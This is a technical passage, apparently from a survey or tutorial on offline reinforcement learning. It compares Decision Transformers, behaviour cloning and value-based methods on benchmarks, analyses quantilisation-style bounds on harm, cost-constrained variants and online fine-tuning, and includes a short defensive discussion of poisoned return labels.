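Plain cloning did best on data generated by people. With demonstrations from one skilled operator, it succeeded 91.3 per cent of the time, averaged over three robot-arm tasks, compared with 83.1 per cent for DT and 45.6 per cent for CQL. With demonstrations from the least skilled operators, the figures were 59.5, 52.4 and 5.8 per cent. Cloning led for all eight combinations of operators.

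To find out why DT did worse, Bhargava and colleagues trained a transformer without the return label. On the skilled operator's demonstrations of fitting a square nut onto a peg, it succeeded 52.0 per cent of the time, compared with 53.3 for DT and 78.7 for the feedforward clone. The transformer caused the deficit, and the label made almost no difference because the returns were all alike. On the machine-generated can data, which mixed good and bad episodes, adding the label raised the transformer's success rate from 48.7 to 92.8 per cent.

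These results also qualify DT's win over IQL on the 25 human pen demonstrations. In Bhargava and colleagues' runs, plain cloning scored 85.7 on that task, ahead of DT at 78.4 and CQL at 72.5. TD3+BC and IQL beat both the RCSL methods and the cloned policies on most of the other datasets Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested.

Longer tasks favoured the supervised methods, at least with skilled demonstrations. The table lists four robot-arm tasks from shortest to longest.

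| Success rate (%) | DT | CQL | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 100 | 92.7 | 100 |
| Move a can | 96.0 | 38.0 | 95.3 |
| Fit a square nut | 53.3 | 5.3 | 78.7 |
| Transport an object | 1.3 | 0 | 29.3 |

After Bhargava and colleagues added random data to these datasets, DT did best and cloning did poorly. An engineer who has human demonstrations mixed with exploratory behaviour should therefore try DT, or remove the random episodes and clone the rest.

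### Larger state spaces and noise

CQL did better than DT on a simulated humanoid, whose state consists of 376 numbers, compared with 11 for Hopper. CQL scored 49.5 on the medium data, against 23.7 for DT, and averaged 55.8 over three datasets, against 43.2 for DT.

Bhargava and colleagues tested the effect of chance by adding random noise to the actions when the policies ran. With moderate noise and medium-expert data, all three methods lost about the same proportion of their scores. With heavy noise and medium-replay data, CQL was more robust than DT. But the training data came from deterministic simulators, so the return labels contained no luck from the environment. The experiment therefore measures how well a policy performs under disturbances, and gives little evidence about training on a log in which some high returns were lucky, as in the gambling example.

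### More data and larger networks

Researchers hoped that RCSL would improve with scale as language models had. Lee and colleagues' Multi-Game Decision Transformer (2022) supported this hope, because larger versions scored higher across 41 Atari games.

Bhargava and colleagues examined data and network size separately on four Atari games. Five times as much data raised DT's average score by a factor of 2.5, and the gains continued until the dataset reached 1.5 million steps. Adding layers alone, from 6 up to 64, did not help and may have hurt. Networks with more than 3.5 million parameters beat smaller ones on the same data only when they increased both data and network size. They recommend collecting more data before enlarging the network.

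Scaling no longer distinguishes RCSL from value-based methods. Bhargava and colleagues cite *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales and Generalizes* (2023), in which CQL beat DT on low-quality Atari data with dense rewards.

DT also takes longer to train. Brandfonbrener and colleagues needed 5 to 10 hours for each DT run on CPUs and less than an hour for any other method. Caunhye and Jeewa report 7.5 hours for DT, 5 for CQL and 2 for IQL. These times depend heavily on the code. When Jackson and colleagues rewrote CQL, its training time on one GPU fell from 180 minutes in a popular library to under 10.

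### Value-based methods since CQL

Most of the comparisons above use CQL to represent value-based training, so they may overstate RCSL's relative performance. Jackson and colleagues left CQL out of their unified algorithm because its performance did not justify its complexity. In their tests on nine D4RL datasets, ReBRAC was the best method on five datasets for some number of trial episodes, and IQL was on four. No algorithm did well on all nine. They also note that an earlier study of evaluation budgets by Kurenkov and Kolesnikov found that cloning outperformed every value-based method it tested.

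Newer work often uses OGBench, which Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) designed to test stitching, long tasks and control under randomness. Its 85 datasets cover eight types of environment. Park and colleagues built it for goal-reaching tasks, but researchers also use versions with ordinary rewards.

Recent methods have made progress on it partly by bootstrapping less. The Bellman update uses one recorded reward and then an estimate. An *n-step* target uses n rewards first:

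G = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ Q(sₙ, aₙ)

With n = 1, this is the one-step target for the current policy. If n reaches the end of the episode, G no longer includes the value estimate and is the discounted return-to-go, similar to the label RCSL uses. In a task of 1,000 steps, a reward at the end takes 1,000 updates to reach the start when n = 1, but 40 when n = 25. But the recorded rewards depend on the behaviour policy's later decisions, so a large n brings back some of RCSL's dependence on data quality.

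Chung, Lee and Oh (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models*, tested this trade-off on 100 OGBench tasks. One version of their algorithm averaged n-step targets from the recorded trajectories. Their full method instead trains a model to predict the state n steps ahead under the current policy, so it doesn't depend on what the behaviour policy did next. It caps n because distant states are hard to predict.

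| Average success rate (%) | One-step (ReBRAC) | Recorded n-step targets | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 standard tasks | 35 | 52 | 55 |
| 25 tasks with noisy data | 23 | 23 | 39 |
| 25 long tasks | 5 | 13 | 22 |

IQL averaged 23 per cent on the standard tasks. Recorded n-step targets improved results on those tasks but made no difference on the noisy data. The long tasks remain mostly unsolved, even with ten times as much data. Chung and colleagues did not test any RCSL method, so their results show progress among value-based methods but cannot be used to rank them against DT.

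The old instability has decreased but not disappeared. The full method's average on the standard tasks varied by only one point between runs, but by nine on one group of mazes. When Chung and colleagues let the algorithm bootstrap from states where the episode had already ended, performance fell sharply on every task they checked. Without a schedule that gradually lengthened the horizon, the method failed to learn one large maze. On another maze, the model had to follow recorded actions throughout, while on other tasks it did better when it relied more on the learned policy. The method learned one long task with only one of the three caps they tried. They used the same values for these settings on all tasks, but tuned the strength of the imitation penalty separately.

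Simple methods can still score highest on the newer benchmark. In *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), a variant of behaviour cloning succeeded 71 per cent of the time at moving a rolling point across a large maze. IQL reached 34 per cent, and none of the other 11 methods exceeded 50. On a task in another environment, the same variant reached 13 per cent, while the best method reached 87.

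### Choosing a method

Every comparison should begin with plain cloning and with top-% cloning at two or three percentages, such as 2, 10 and 25. Both baselines take minutes to set up, and they show how much of a score comes from the data alone and how much from selecting good episodes.

The baselines need as much care as the method under test. Bhargava and colleagues' behavior-cloning baseline scored 9.8 on HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, where other published runs reach about 37. A baseline that weak makes other methods look better by comparison. Each method should also get the same number of trial episodes for tuning and at least five training runs.

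After that, the choice depends on the task and the data. Most of the recommendations below rest on only one or two experiments, so they are suggestions for what to try first.

| Condition | Method to try after the baselines | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations of similar quality | Keep plain cloning | It beat DT and CQL on every mixture of operators |
| Human demonstrations mixed with random behaviour | DT | It kept its score on long tasks, where plain cloning did poorly |
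| Reward only at the end, with many successful episodes | Keep top-% cloning unless DT clearly beats it | The two were about level, and the clone trained three times faster |
| Dense rewards and varied data | IQL or ReBRAC | Value-based methods led in locomotion and on Ant |
| Few trajectories, but with high returns and dense rewards | A value-based method, checked against cloning | CQL needed a quarter as much good data as DT, but cloning won on the pen task |
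| Returns that depend on luck | A value-based method, or RCSL with averaged labels | Ordinary return labels reward lucky gambles |
| Good steps spread over different trajectories | A value-based method | It can combine them, as the ant mazes show |
| No trial runs allowed | Cloning, or RCSL with a target set from the log | Value-based scores usually assume tuning in the environment |
| One policy needed at several levels of skill | RCSL | Cloning and value-based methods produce only one level per training run |

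## Keeping actions close to the data, and what this does for safety

The comparisons above rank methods by average score, which leaves out any harm that the reward function does not include. A warehouse robot could earn the full reward for a delivery and still scrape a shelf on the way. RCSL has an advantage here over methods that search for the highest-valued action. In the goods-lift example, such a method sent the robot to the lift because of a wrong estimate for an action that nobody had logged. In the RCSL formula, π(a|s,g) = β(a|s) · P(g|s,a) / P(g|s), an action that the behaviour policy never took has β(a|s) = 0, so its probability is zero for any target return. Conditioning on a return only makes logged actions more or less likely, and the return coverage α_f limits the size of that change.

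### How far harm can rise

Suppose that the environment is deterministic, the network reproduces the conditional probabilities exactly, and the program subtracts each reward from the target. The probability that the policy produces a given trajectory is then the product, over all its steps, of β(a|s) and the ratio P(target|s,a) / P(target|s). Because the action fixes the reward and the next state, the chance of meeting the target after acting at one step equals the chance of meeting the reduced target from the next state. Each numerator therefore cancels the denominator of the following step, which leaves

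P_π(τ) = P_β(τ) · 1(τ meets the target) / α_f

P_β(τ) is the probability of trajectory τ under the behaviour policy, and α_f is the probability that the behaviour policy meets the target from that starting state. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' proof of Theorem 1 reduces to this expression when ε is zero. Running the policy amounts to drawing at random from the trajectories in the data that met the target.

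Now let c(τ) be any harm that is never negative, such as the number of collisions. Its average under the policy is

E_π[c] = E_β[c(τ) · 1(τ meets the target)] / α_f ≤ E_β[c] / α_f

The inequality holds because the trajectories that missed the target can only add harm to the right-hand side. Average harm can therefore rise by at most a factor of 1/α_f, even if we don't know in advance what the harm is.

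Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 episodes in a log are harmful and 50 reach the target. If all 10 harmful episodes are among those 50, the policy causes harm 20 per cent of the time, which is the maximum. If harm is unrelated to the return, the rate stays at 1 per cent, and if harmful episodes always miss the target, it falls to zero.

The same reasoning gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Each trajectory that the policy can produce is 1/α_f times as likely as it was in the data, so the divergence is log(1/α_f), or about 3.0 here. A bound based only on the divergence is much weaker. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a standard inequality under which the average of a quantity with range M changes by at most M√(d/2) when the divergence is d. For a harm between 0 and 1, this allows a rise of 1.22, which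 is no limit because the average can't rise by more than 1. The 1/α_f cap is stronger because the limit it sets gets smaller the rarer the harm was in the data.

The derivation also assumes that the policy sees everything the behaviour policy's choices depended on. Suppose one operator leaves a gate open and drives slowly, while another shuts it and drives fast. A policy that cannot see the gate or remember earlier steps may leave it open and drive fast, which neither operator did. A transformer that reads the history can avoid this combination, but reading the history also makes it worse at stitching.

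### Quantilisation

Before the Decision Transformer existed, Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a similar scheme called *quantilisation* as an alternative to maximising a score that omits some of what people care about. A *q-quantiliser* ranks the actions in some trusted distribution by expected score, then picks at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a 0.1-quantiliser does at most 10 times as much harm on average as sampling from the trusted distribution, and a 0.01-quantiliser at most 100 times. Taylor also proved that no strategy with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected score.

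Top-% cloning is a quantiliser that uses the logged data as its trusted distribution. RCSL is similar, but it selects one level of return instead of everything above a threshold. Both methods have the same cap on how much more likely an action can become than it was in the data if the target return is as rare as returns above the threshold.

Taylor's scheme has limits that carry over to RCSL. It depends heavily on the choice of trusted distribution, and a log of reckless driving makes a poor one. It also behaves badly in repeated games. If a 0.1-quantiliser makes two choices in a row, a harm that requires one particular pair of choices can become 100 times as likely. Subtracting rewards from the target prevents this multiplication within an episode, because the factors cancel. They do not cancel in Reinformer and R²CSL, which set a fresh high target at every state. With a coverage of 50 per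 cent at each of ten steps, the cap on how many times as likely a harm can become would be 2¹⁰, or 1,024. These methods can stitch because they leave the set of recorded trajectories, and the cap of 1/α_f applies only inside that set.

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, separated performance into an explicit reward U, which the designer wrote down, and an implicit reward I, which the designer left out. If the demonstrations lose at most k of the implicit reward on average, and no action gains more than c of it, a q-quantiliser satisfies

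E[U + I] ≥ E[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q

With k = 0.01, q = 0.05 and c = 0, the deduction is 0.2, as in the example above. With c = 1, it rises to 19.2. An average implicit reward near zero can result from large benefits in some demonstrations and large harms in others, and selecting on the explicit reward may keep only the harmful ones. The derivation therefore requires that harm never be negative. If the implicit reward has a lower limit but no upper one, the best guarantee comes from either plain imitation or maximising the explicit reward. If it has no limit in either direction, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

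Carey tested quantilisers on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for how far it leaned forward, while the true reward was for staying up and moving ahead. Reinforcement learning agents exploited the flawed reward in all three tasks, and the quantilisers beat them each time. On the hopping robot, a quantiliser that kept the top 1 per cent of demonstrations also clearly beat imitating all of them, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee applied only to one of those two, a pinball game.

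### Where the cap stops applying

A target that no logged trajectory reached has a coverage of zero, so the cap is infinite and the policy's behaviour depends on how the network extrapolates. Even when some trajectories reached the target, a real network does not reproduce the data exactly. Carey proves that a strategy that gives any probability to an action absent from the demonstrations can do arbitrarily badly. Decision Transformers trained with squared error can do this, as when the robot steers between the belt and the lift. A categorical output reduces the risk.

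Small errors also accumulate. If the network has a 0.1 per cent chance per step of choosing an action outside the data, 63 per cent of 1,000-step episodes contain at least one such action. The robot may then be in a state that the log does not cover, where further errors are more likely.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) raises a related problem for policies that have to stay close to a learned imitator of trusted behaviour. Such a policy may still stray from the person being imitated, especially in new situations. An imitator that considers many hypotheses gives some probability to simple behaviour that it has no evidence against, and policies that nearly maximise a reward tend to be simple, so the constraint may allow them. The paper suggests an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but the exact version takes too much computation to be practical.

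Randomness in the environment can break the cap even when the network is perfect. Suppose one delivery run in ten is randomly delayed after it starts. Undelayed runs always reach the target, but delayed runs reach it only if the robot drives dangerously fast, which the behaviour policy did in 1 per cent of delayed runs.

| Per 10,000 runs in the log | Number | Met the target |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 9,000 | 9,000 |
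| Delay, normal speed | 990 | 0 |
| Delay, dangerous speed | 10 | 10 |

Coverage is 90.1 per cent and only 0.1 per cent of runs in the data were dangerous, so the formula would cap the policy's rate of dangerous runs at about 0.11 per cent. But the policy keeps the same target after a delay, and every delayed run that met it was dangerous. The policy therefore speeds whenever it is late, which happens in 10 per cent of runs. The cancellation fails because the delay lowers the chance of meeting the target by an amount that no action caused. A builder can look for this problem by checking coverage at the start and at later states, including those that follow bad luck.

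The cap can also hold and still be too loose to help, because a high target selects high-scoring behaviour even when it is harmful. Dangerous speed, for example, gets parcels delivered sooner.

### When the return measures the wrong thing

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analysed what happens when the recorded score is the true value plus an error and, as in top-% cloning, only outcomes scoring above a threshold are selected. As the threshold rises without limit, the result depends on how often the error takes extreme values.

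When the error is *heavy-tailed*, extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. If such an error is independent of a true value with a much lighter tail, the average true value falls back to its level without selection as selection for high scores gets stronger, because very high scores come almost entirely from errors. If the error is independent of the true value and has light enough tails, and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value rises without limit.

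Suppose that the true values of episodes follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a faulty sensor adds 100 to the recorded return of one episode in 1,000. Keeping the top 10 per cent of episodes by recorded return gives an average true value of about 1.7, because only one in a hundred of them has the glitch. Keeping the top 0.1 per cent selects only glitches, so the average true value is 0. A moderate target is therefore safer than an extreme one, even when the log contains extreme returns.

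Kwa and colleagues also examined two open-source reward models, which are networks that score language model outputs, and found that the scores were consistent with light tails. They caution that the independence assumption does not seem to hold in practice and that future reward models could have heavy-tailed errors.

### Adding a limit on cost

If the log records a harm, a designer can condition on it directly. *Safe reinforcement learning* gives each step a cost as well as a reward and looks for the highest-return policy whose average total cost stays within a budget. The obvious extension of DT adds a *cost-to-go* token, the sum of later costs, next to the return-to-go. At run time, the program sets this token to the budget and subtracts each cost as it occurs.

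Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that this was not enough. The user can ask for a return that no trajectory achieved within the budget, and nothing in training makes the network put the budget ahead of the return. Their Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) adds artificial examples of this conflict to the training data. If the best return within a budget of 10 is 80, for instance, CDT copies that trajectory and labels the copy as the response to a request for a return of 95 and a cost of 10. The network learns to stay within the budget even when it then falls short of the requested return. CDT also samples its actions from a bell curve instead of always outputting a single action, and its training objective includes a bonus for randomness.

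The table gives averages over five simulated driving, flying and walking tasks. A cost above 1 exceeds the budget. A reward of 0 corresponds to the worst trajectory in the dataset, and 100 to the best.

| Method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 83.0 | 0.72 |
| Cloning only the trajectories within the budget | 71.0 | 0.39 |
| DT with a cost token | 86.4 | 4.42 |
| CDT without the artificial examples | 85.0 | 1.54 |
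| CDT without random actions | 86.0 | 4.55 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian, a value-based method | 79.5 | 2.67 |

Only CDT and the cloned policy stayed within the budget on all five tasks. These are measured averages over 20 episodes and three training runs, not guarantees. A policy with an average cost of 0.72 can still exceed the budget in many individual episodes.

CDT did less well in a larger test. Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, ran it on 21 tasks from the SafetyGym benchmark, and its average cost exceeded the budget on 12 of them. They argue that the problem is treating a cost budget like a return target. A policy should aim to hit the target but only to stay under the budget, and few trajectories cost exactly as much as the budget allows.

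The Boundary-to-Region (B2R) method discards every trajectory that went over the budget and shifts the cost labels of the others so that they all start at the budget. With a budget of 10, a trajectory that cost 4 starts with a label of 10 and ends with 6. A user who requests the budget then gets behaviour learned from all the safe trajectories. B2R exceeded the budget on only 2 of the 21 tasks, and on 3 of 38 in the full comparison. It was safer than CDT, but its average reward on the 21 tasks was 0.42, more than a fifth below CDT's 0.54.

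B2R comes with a theorem on the chance of staying within the budget, but the theorem assumes that the policy's implicit predictions of cost are accurate and that its planned cost leaves a margin. A builder cannot easily check either condition. The guarantee can also be very weak. For episodes of 1,000 steps with costs of up to 1 per step and a budget of 10, the guaranteed chance of staying within the budget is at most 18 per cent, even if the planned cost is zero and the predictions are perfect.

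In *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended Theorem 1 to pairs of return and cost targets. The gap between the requested and achieved return and cost has the same form as before, but the coverage α is now the probability that the data reach both targets. If 10 per cent of trajectories have the desired return but only 0.5 per cent have both the desired return and the desired cost, 1/α rises from 10 to 200. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a nearly deterministic environment, so it is more useful for explaining failures than for certifying a trained policy. Their method, RCDT, adds a penalty on estimated cost that adjusts during training, gives more weight to trajectories with a good balance of return and cost, and uses a learned value function to push towards high returns. They report better trade-offs than earlier methods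 over a range of budgets.

By the derivation above, conditioning on a second quantity also raises the cap on how often any harm that the cost does not record can occur, because joint coverage is low. At a coverage of 0.5 per cent, an unrecorded harm that occurred in 0.1 per cent of episodes could rise to 20 per cent, compared with 1 per cent with the return target alone. *CORMA* (2026) addresses several constraints at once, which makes suitable trajectories even rarer. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the cost-to-go token and combines it with Q-learning.

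Conditioning on cost does not remove the effect of luck either. Suppose an agent takes a short cut past a pedestrian crossing in 100 of 1,000 episodes. Ninety of these return 10 at no cost, and the other ten end in a collision. In the remaining 900, the agent takes the long way and the return is 6. The agent took the short cut in every episode with a return of 10 and a cost of zero, so a policy conditioned on those targets always takes it and collides in 10 per cent of episodes, compared with 1 per cent in the data.

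### Robustness to bad targets and bad data

Liu and colleagues raised CDT's target return beyond what the data supported while keeping the cost target fixed. As the target return rose, the cost of the version without artificial examples also rose and eventually exceeded the cost target, while the full version stayed within it. When they varied the cost target, CDT's actual cost followed it closely, then levelled off beyond the highest cost in the data. A cloned policy that received the cost target as an input did worse in this test, and its cost rose sharply on one driving task.

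They tested bad data much less thoroughly. Their analysis assumes a clean dataset in which a policy could reliably reproduce every trajectory. To deal with lucky trajectories, CDT filters out outliers with unusually high returns and low costs. The filter would not help in the short-cut example, because lucky episodes make up 9 per cent of the log. Bhargava and colleagues' test, which added random behaviour to the datasets, was also mild, because the return labels were correct.

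False labels are a bigger threat, because RCSL relies on the return to tell good behaviour from bad. Suppose a log contains 1,000 honest episodes, 50 of which reach the target, and an attacker adds ten harmful episodes falsely labelled as reaching it. The policy will then imitate the attacker one time in six. If the false returns are higher than any honest return and the user sets the target to the dataset's maximum, the policy will imitate the attacker every time. The 1/α_f cap still holds for the corrupted log, but about 1 per cent of that log is now harmful. Setting the target at a quantile of the returns limits the damage, and recomputing returns from the original sensor records may expose the false labels.

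### What the cap costs in performance

In many tasks, return is never negative, so the same inequality also limits how much the policy can improve. With a coverage of 50 per cent, the policy can at most double the behaviour policy's average return. The table shows the trade-off between return and harm for top-% cloning in a deterministic environment, assuming returns are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and harm occurs in 1 per cent of episodes.

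| Share of episodes kept | Average return | Highest possible rate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 1% |
| 50% | 75 | 2% |
| 10% | 95 | 10% |
| 5% | 97.5 | 20% |
| 1% | 99.5 | 100% |

Going from 100 per cent to 10 per cent gains 45 points and raises the cap to 10 per cent, while going on to 1 per cent gains only another 4.5 points and removes the cap. The best percentage depends on how the returns are distributed. *when to use quantilization* notes that the method is useful when some fairly common actions do much better than average, and that plain imitation is the better choice otherwise.

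*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about flawed rewards in general. It proves that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a flawed reward will cause a catastrophe unless the reward contains an astronomical amount of information about the true one. It also proves that an agent kept close enough to a base distribution can use a flawed reward and still improve on today's performance, but a builder has to decide how tight to make this constraint.

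The cap holds only for a fixed log. If the policy collects new episodes and then trains on them alone, the trajectories it selected become the new base distribution, and the caps from each round multiply. With a coverage of 5 per cent, a harm could become up to 400 times as common after two rounds as it was in the original data.

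## Continuing the training online with the supervised loss

A policy that trains on its own episodes loses the protection of a fixed log, but it may reach returns that the log never contained. RCSL can train this way without a value function. The program conditions the policy on a high return, runs an episode, labels the episode with the return it actually earned, and trains the policy on it with the same supervised loss as before.

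### The upside-down loop

In 2019, Srivastava and colleagues built this loop without any offline data, using commands that ask for a return within a number of steps.

```
buffer = episodes of random actions
repeat:
    train the policy to predict actions from
        (state, return-to-go, steps left) for episodes in the buffer
    best = the highest-return episodes in the buffer
    M, S = mean and standard deviation of the returns in best
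    repeat 20 times:
        steps  = mean length of the episodes in best
        return = random number between M and M + S
        run one episode with the command (return, steps)
        add it to the buffer with the rewards it earned
    keep only the Z episodes with the highest returns
```

If the best episodes have a mean return M of 180 and a standard deviation of 20, the program sets the desired return for new episodes between 180 and 200. Some of the new episodes may have higher returns than the old ones, which raises M for the next round. The loss does not favour high returns, so the improvement comes from the commands and from the buffer, which discards the worst episodes.

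The best settings differed widely between tasks. For a simulated lunar lander, the buffer held 600 episodes, the best 100 determined the commands, and the program made 150 gradient updates per round. For Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, the buffer held 50 episodes and only the best one determined the command. The standard deviation of one return is zero, so the commanded return always equaled the highest return so far, and progress depended on episodes that happened to exceed it.

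Over 20 training runs per task, the loop solved the lunar lander task about as well as a deep Q-network, though an actor–critic method learned faster. It clearly beat both on a fireball-dodging video game. It learned to balance a double pendulum much more slowly than the standard algorithms, and one run stalled at the start. These runs used 5 to 10 million steps of interaction. When Srivastava and colleagues moved all the reward to the end of the episode, the loop kept much of its performance, while most of the standard algorithms became unstable, slowed down or failed.

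Networks that concatenated the command with the state gave very inconsistent results, so Srivastava and colleagues used layers in which the command multiplies the other inputs, which makes the command hard to ignore.

### Relabelling an episode with its own return

Suppose the program asks the robot in the larger warehouse for 8, and the robot repeats the episode that earns 5.

| Step | Reward | Target during the episode | Label for training |
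|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Drive to near aisle | −1 | 8 | 5 |
| 2. Drive to far aisle | −1 | 9 | 6 |
| 3. Load crate | 5 | 10 | 7 |
| 4. Pick up parcel | 2 | 5 | 2 |

*Hindsight relabelling* replaces the third column with the fourth, which is computed the same way as for an offline log, and leaves the states, actions and rewards unchanged. The trajectory that aimed for a return of 8 but earned 5 becomes a correct example of how to earn 5.

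Without relabelling, the network would learn that these actions earn a return of 8. Every new episode would be labelled with the same requested return, whatever it actually earned, so the labels would not distinguish good episodes from bad ones. The policy would be trained to imitate what it already does when given that request.

Relabelling does not correct for luck. It is also incompatible with training methods that rely on importance sampling, such as PPO, according to *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* (2026).

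### The Online Decision Transformer

The Online Decision Transformer (ODT) of Zheng and colleagues starts from a policy pretrained on offline data and is allowed a small amount of online interaction. The original Decision Transformer always outputs the same action for the same input, so it explores very little. ODT instead outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian for each action dimension and samples from it to collect episodes. For evaluation it uses the mean, which generally scores higher.

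Maximising likelihood alone could shrink the variance until exploration stops. ODT therefore sets a floor, β, on the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how spread out its actions are. For a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the entropy of one action dimension is ½ log(2πeσ²), which is negative when σ is small. ODT sets β to minus the number of action dimensions. Hopper has three, so its floor is −3, or −1 per dimension. This corresponds to a σ of about 0.09 for actions that range from −1 to 1.

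The entropy floor applies to the average over a window of 20 steps. A policy can meet it with a σ of 0.03 for half the steps and 0.27 for the other half, so it can act precisely when it needs to. SAC applies its entropy floor at every step.

A *dual variable*, λ, enforces the floor. The policy minimises

negative log-likelihood − λ · H

where H is the average entropy. After each policy update, the program adjusts λ by a gradient step on λ(H − β). If the entropy is above the floor, λ falls and the loss approaches ordinary likelihood training. If it is below, λ rises and the policy earns more for being random. On Walker2d's medium data, λ settled at the same value between 0 and 1 from starting values as different as 1 and 100.

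The full procedure is as follows, with the settings for locomotion.

```
pretrain the policy on the offline data for 5,000 to 10,000 updates
buffer = the 1,000 offline trajectories with the highest returns

until the interaction budget runs out:
    target = 2 * expert return
    run one episode, sampling each action from the policy
        and subtracting each reward from the target
    replace the oldest trajectory in the buffer with the new one

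    repeat 300 times:
        draw 256 trajectories, longer ones more often
        for each trajectory:
            compute returns-to-go from the recorded rewards
            cut out a window of 20 steps at random
        nll = average negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions
        H   = average entropy of the policy over the windows
        update the policy by gradient descent on nll - lambda * H
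        update lambda by gradient descent on lambda * (H - beta)
```

The buffer stores whole trajectories because computing a return-to-go requires all the later rewards. It drops the oldest trajectory, whereas the 2019 buffer dropped the worst, so a poor new episode can push out a good one from the offline data. Its contents change slowly. If every episode lasts 1,000 steps, 200,000 online steps add 200 trajectories and replace a fifth of the buffer.

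The program draws each trajectory with a probability proportional to its length, which gives every window roughly the same chance of being selected. In tasks that give a reward for each step survived, longer trajectories also tend to have higher returns.

ODT is also larger than the original model, with four layers of four attention heads and about 13 million parameters.

### What fails without each part

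Zheng and colleagues removed or changed several parts of the procedure to see what each contributes.

| Part | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions with an entropy floor | Deterministic policy trained with squared error | On Hopper, returns fell after 600,000 online steps with a small network; with a large one they rose, then quickly dropped and fluctuated |
| Hindsight relabelling | Keep the requested return as the label | On Hopper's medium data, returns soon levelled off well below ODT's |
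| Buffer started from the best trajectories | Start from random offline trajectories | Slightly lower returns |
| Target of twice the expert return | The expert return itself | About 1.8 points lower on average over eight locomotion datasets |
| 300 updates per episode | A number of updates tied to the length of the new episode | Little benefit |

The method most clearly needs relabelling. The first comparison is harder to interpret because the deterministic version lacks both the random actions and the entropy floor. It doesn't show whether a random policy would remain stable without the floor, or whether averaging the floor over 20 steps is better than applying it at each step. With the small network, the decline began only after three times as many steps as the main experiments used.

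Target size made little difference within this range. Zheng and colleagues also tried rising targets, similar to those of the upside-down loop, but these did worse.

"Online Decision Transformer" (ODT) reports that pretraining to convergence can make the policy explore less well. ODT therefore starts its online phase after at most 10,000 pretraining updates, compared with 100,000 for a policy meant for offline use.

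Most of these tests used Hopper, where online training helped ODT far more than in the other locomotion tasks. They show what keeps the procedure working on a task where it succeeds, but give less guidance for tasks where it barely improves the policy.

### The results as first read

Zheng and colleagues compared ODT with IQL, which can also continue training online. They gave each method 200,000 steps of online interaction after offline training and averaged the results over ten training runs.

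| Dataset | ODT offline | ODT online | Gain | IQL offline | IQL online | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | 66.95 | 97.54 | 30.59 | 63.81 | 66.79 | 2.98 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 86.64 | 88.89 | 2.25 | 92.13 | 96.23 | 4.10 |
| Walker2d medium | 72.19 | 76.79 | 4.60 | 79.89 | 80.33 | 0.44 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 68.92 | 76.86 | 7.94 | 73.67 | 70.55 | −3.12 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 42.72 | 42.16 | −0.56 | 47.37 | 47.41 | 0.04 |
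| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 39.99 | 40.42 | 0.43 | 44.10 | 44.14 | 0.04 |
| Ant medium | 91.33 | 90.79 | −0.54 | 99.92 | 100.85 | 0.93 |
| Ant medium-replay | 86.56 | 91.57 | 5.01 | 91.21 | 91.36 | 0.15 |
| Total | 555.30 | 605.02 | 49.72 | 592.10 | 597.66 | 5.56 |

ODT gained 49.72 points in total, about nine times IQL's 5.56, and finished slightly ahead of IQL. SAC, trained from scratch for the same 200,000 steps, did much worse on every robot except HalfCheetah. On the smallest ant maze, ODT's score rose from 53.1 to 88.5, close to IQL's 89.5. These results suggested that a supervised loss was enough for online improvement.

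### The same results dataset by dataset

Hopper's medium dataset accounts for 30.59 of the 49.72 points gained. Gains on the other seven datasets average 2.7 points, and six of the eight gains are about 5 points or less. The 2.25-point gain on Hopper's medium-replay dataset is within the noise, since the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 points. Scores on HalfCheetah hardly changed. ODT ended at 42.2 there with a million recorded steps to learn from, while SAC reached 55.7 with no offline data.

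IQL's small gain partly reflects its higher starting point, an average of 74.0 compared with 69.4 for ODT. After online training, ODT averaged 75.6 and IQL 74.7. ODT's slight lead comes from Hopper's medium data, where it did much better. Without that dataset, IQL would be ahead by an average of 3.3 points. IQL had the higher final score on five of the eight datasets.

Zheng and colleagues ran IQL with its published default settings, but tuned ODT's learning rate, weight decay and amount of pretraining separately for each dataset. The learning rates differ by up to a factor of 20 across datasets. The 200,000 steps don't include the trial runs used to choose these settings.

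The gains also depend on which policy is used as the baseline. The "offline" scores come from policies with 100,000 pretraining updates, whereas the online runs began from policies with 5,000 to 10,000. The table therefore compares the policies at the end of online training with different policies that were pretrained for longer. That is the right comparison for a user deciding whether to train online, but it does not measure how much a policy improved during online training.

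Yan, Schwing and Wang (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers*, reran ODT with its original settings, using five training runs and up to 500,000 online steps. On the same eight datasets, its final scores averaged 73.9, close to the original 75.6 despite the larger budget. The total gain, measured from where the online phase actually began, was 192.8 points.

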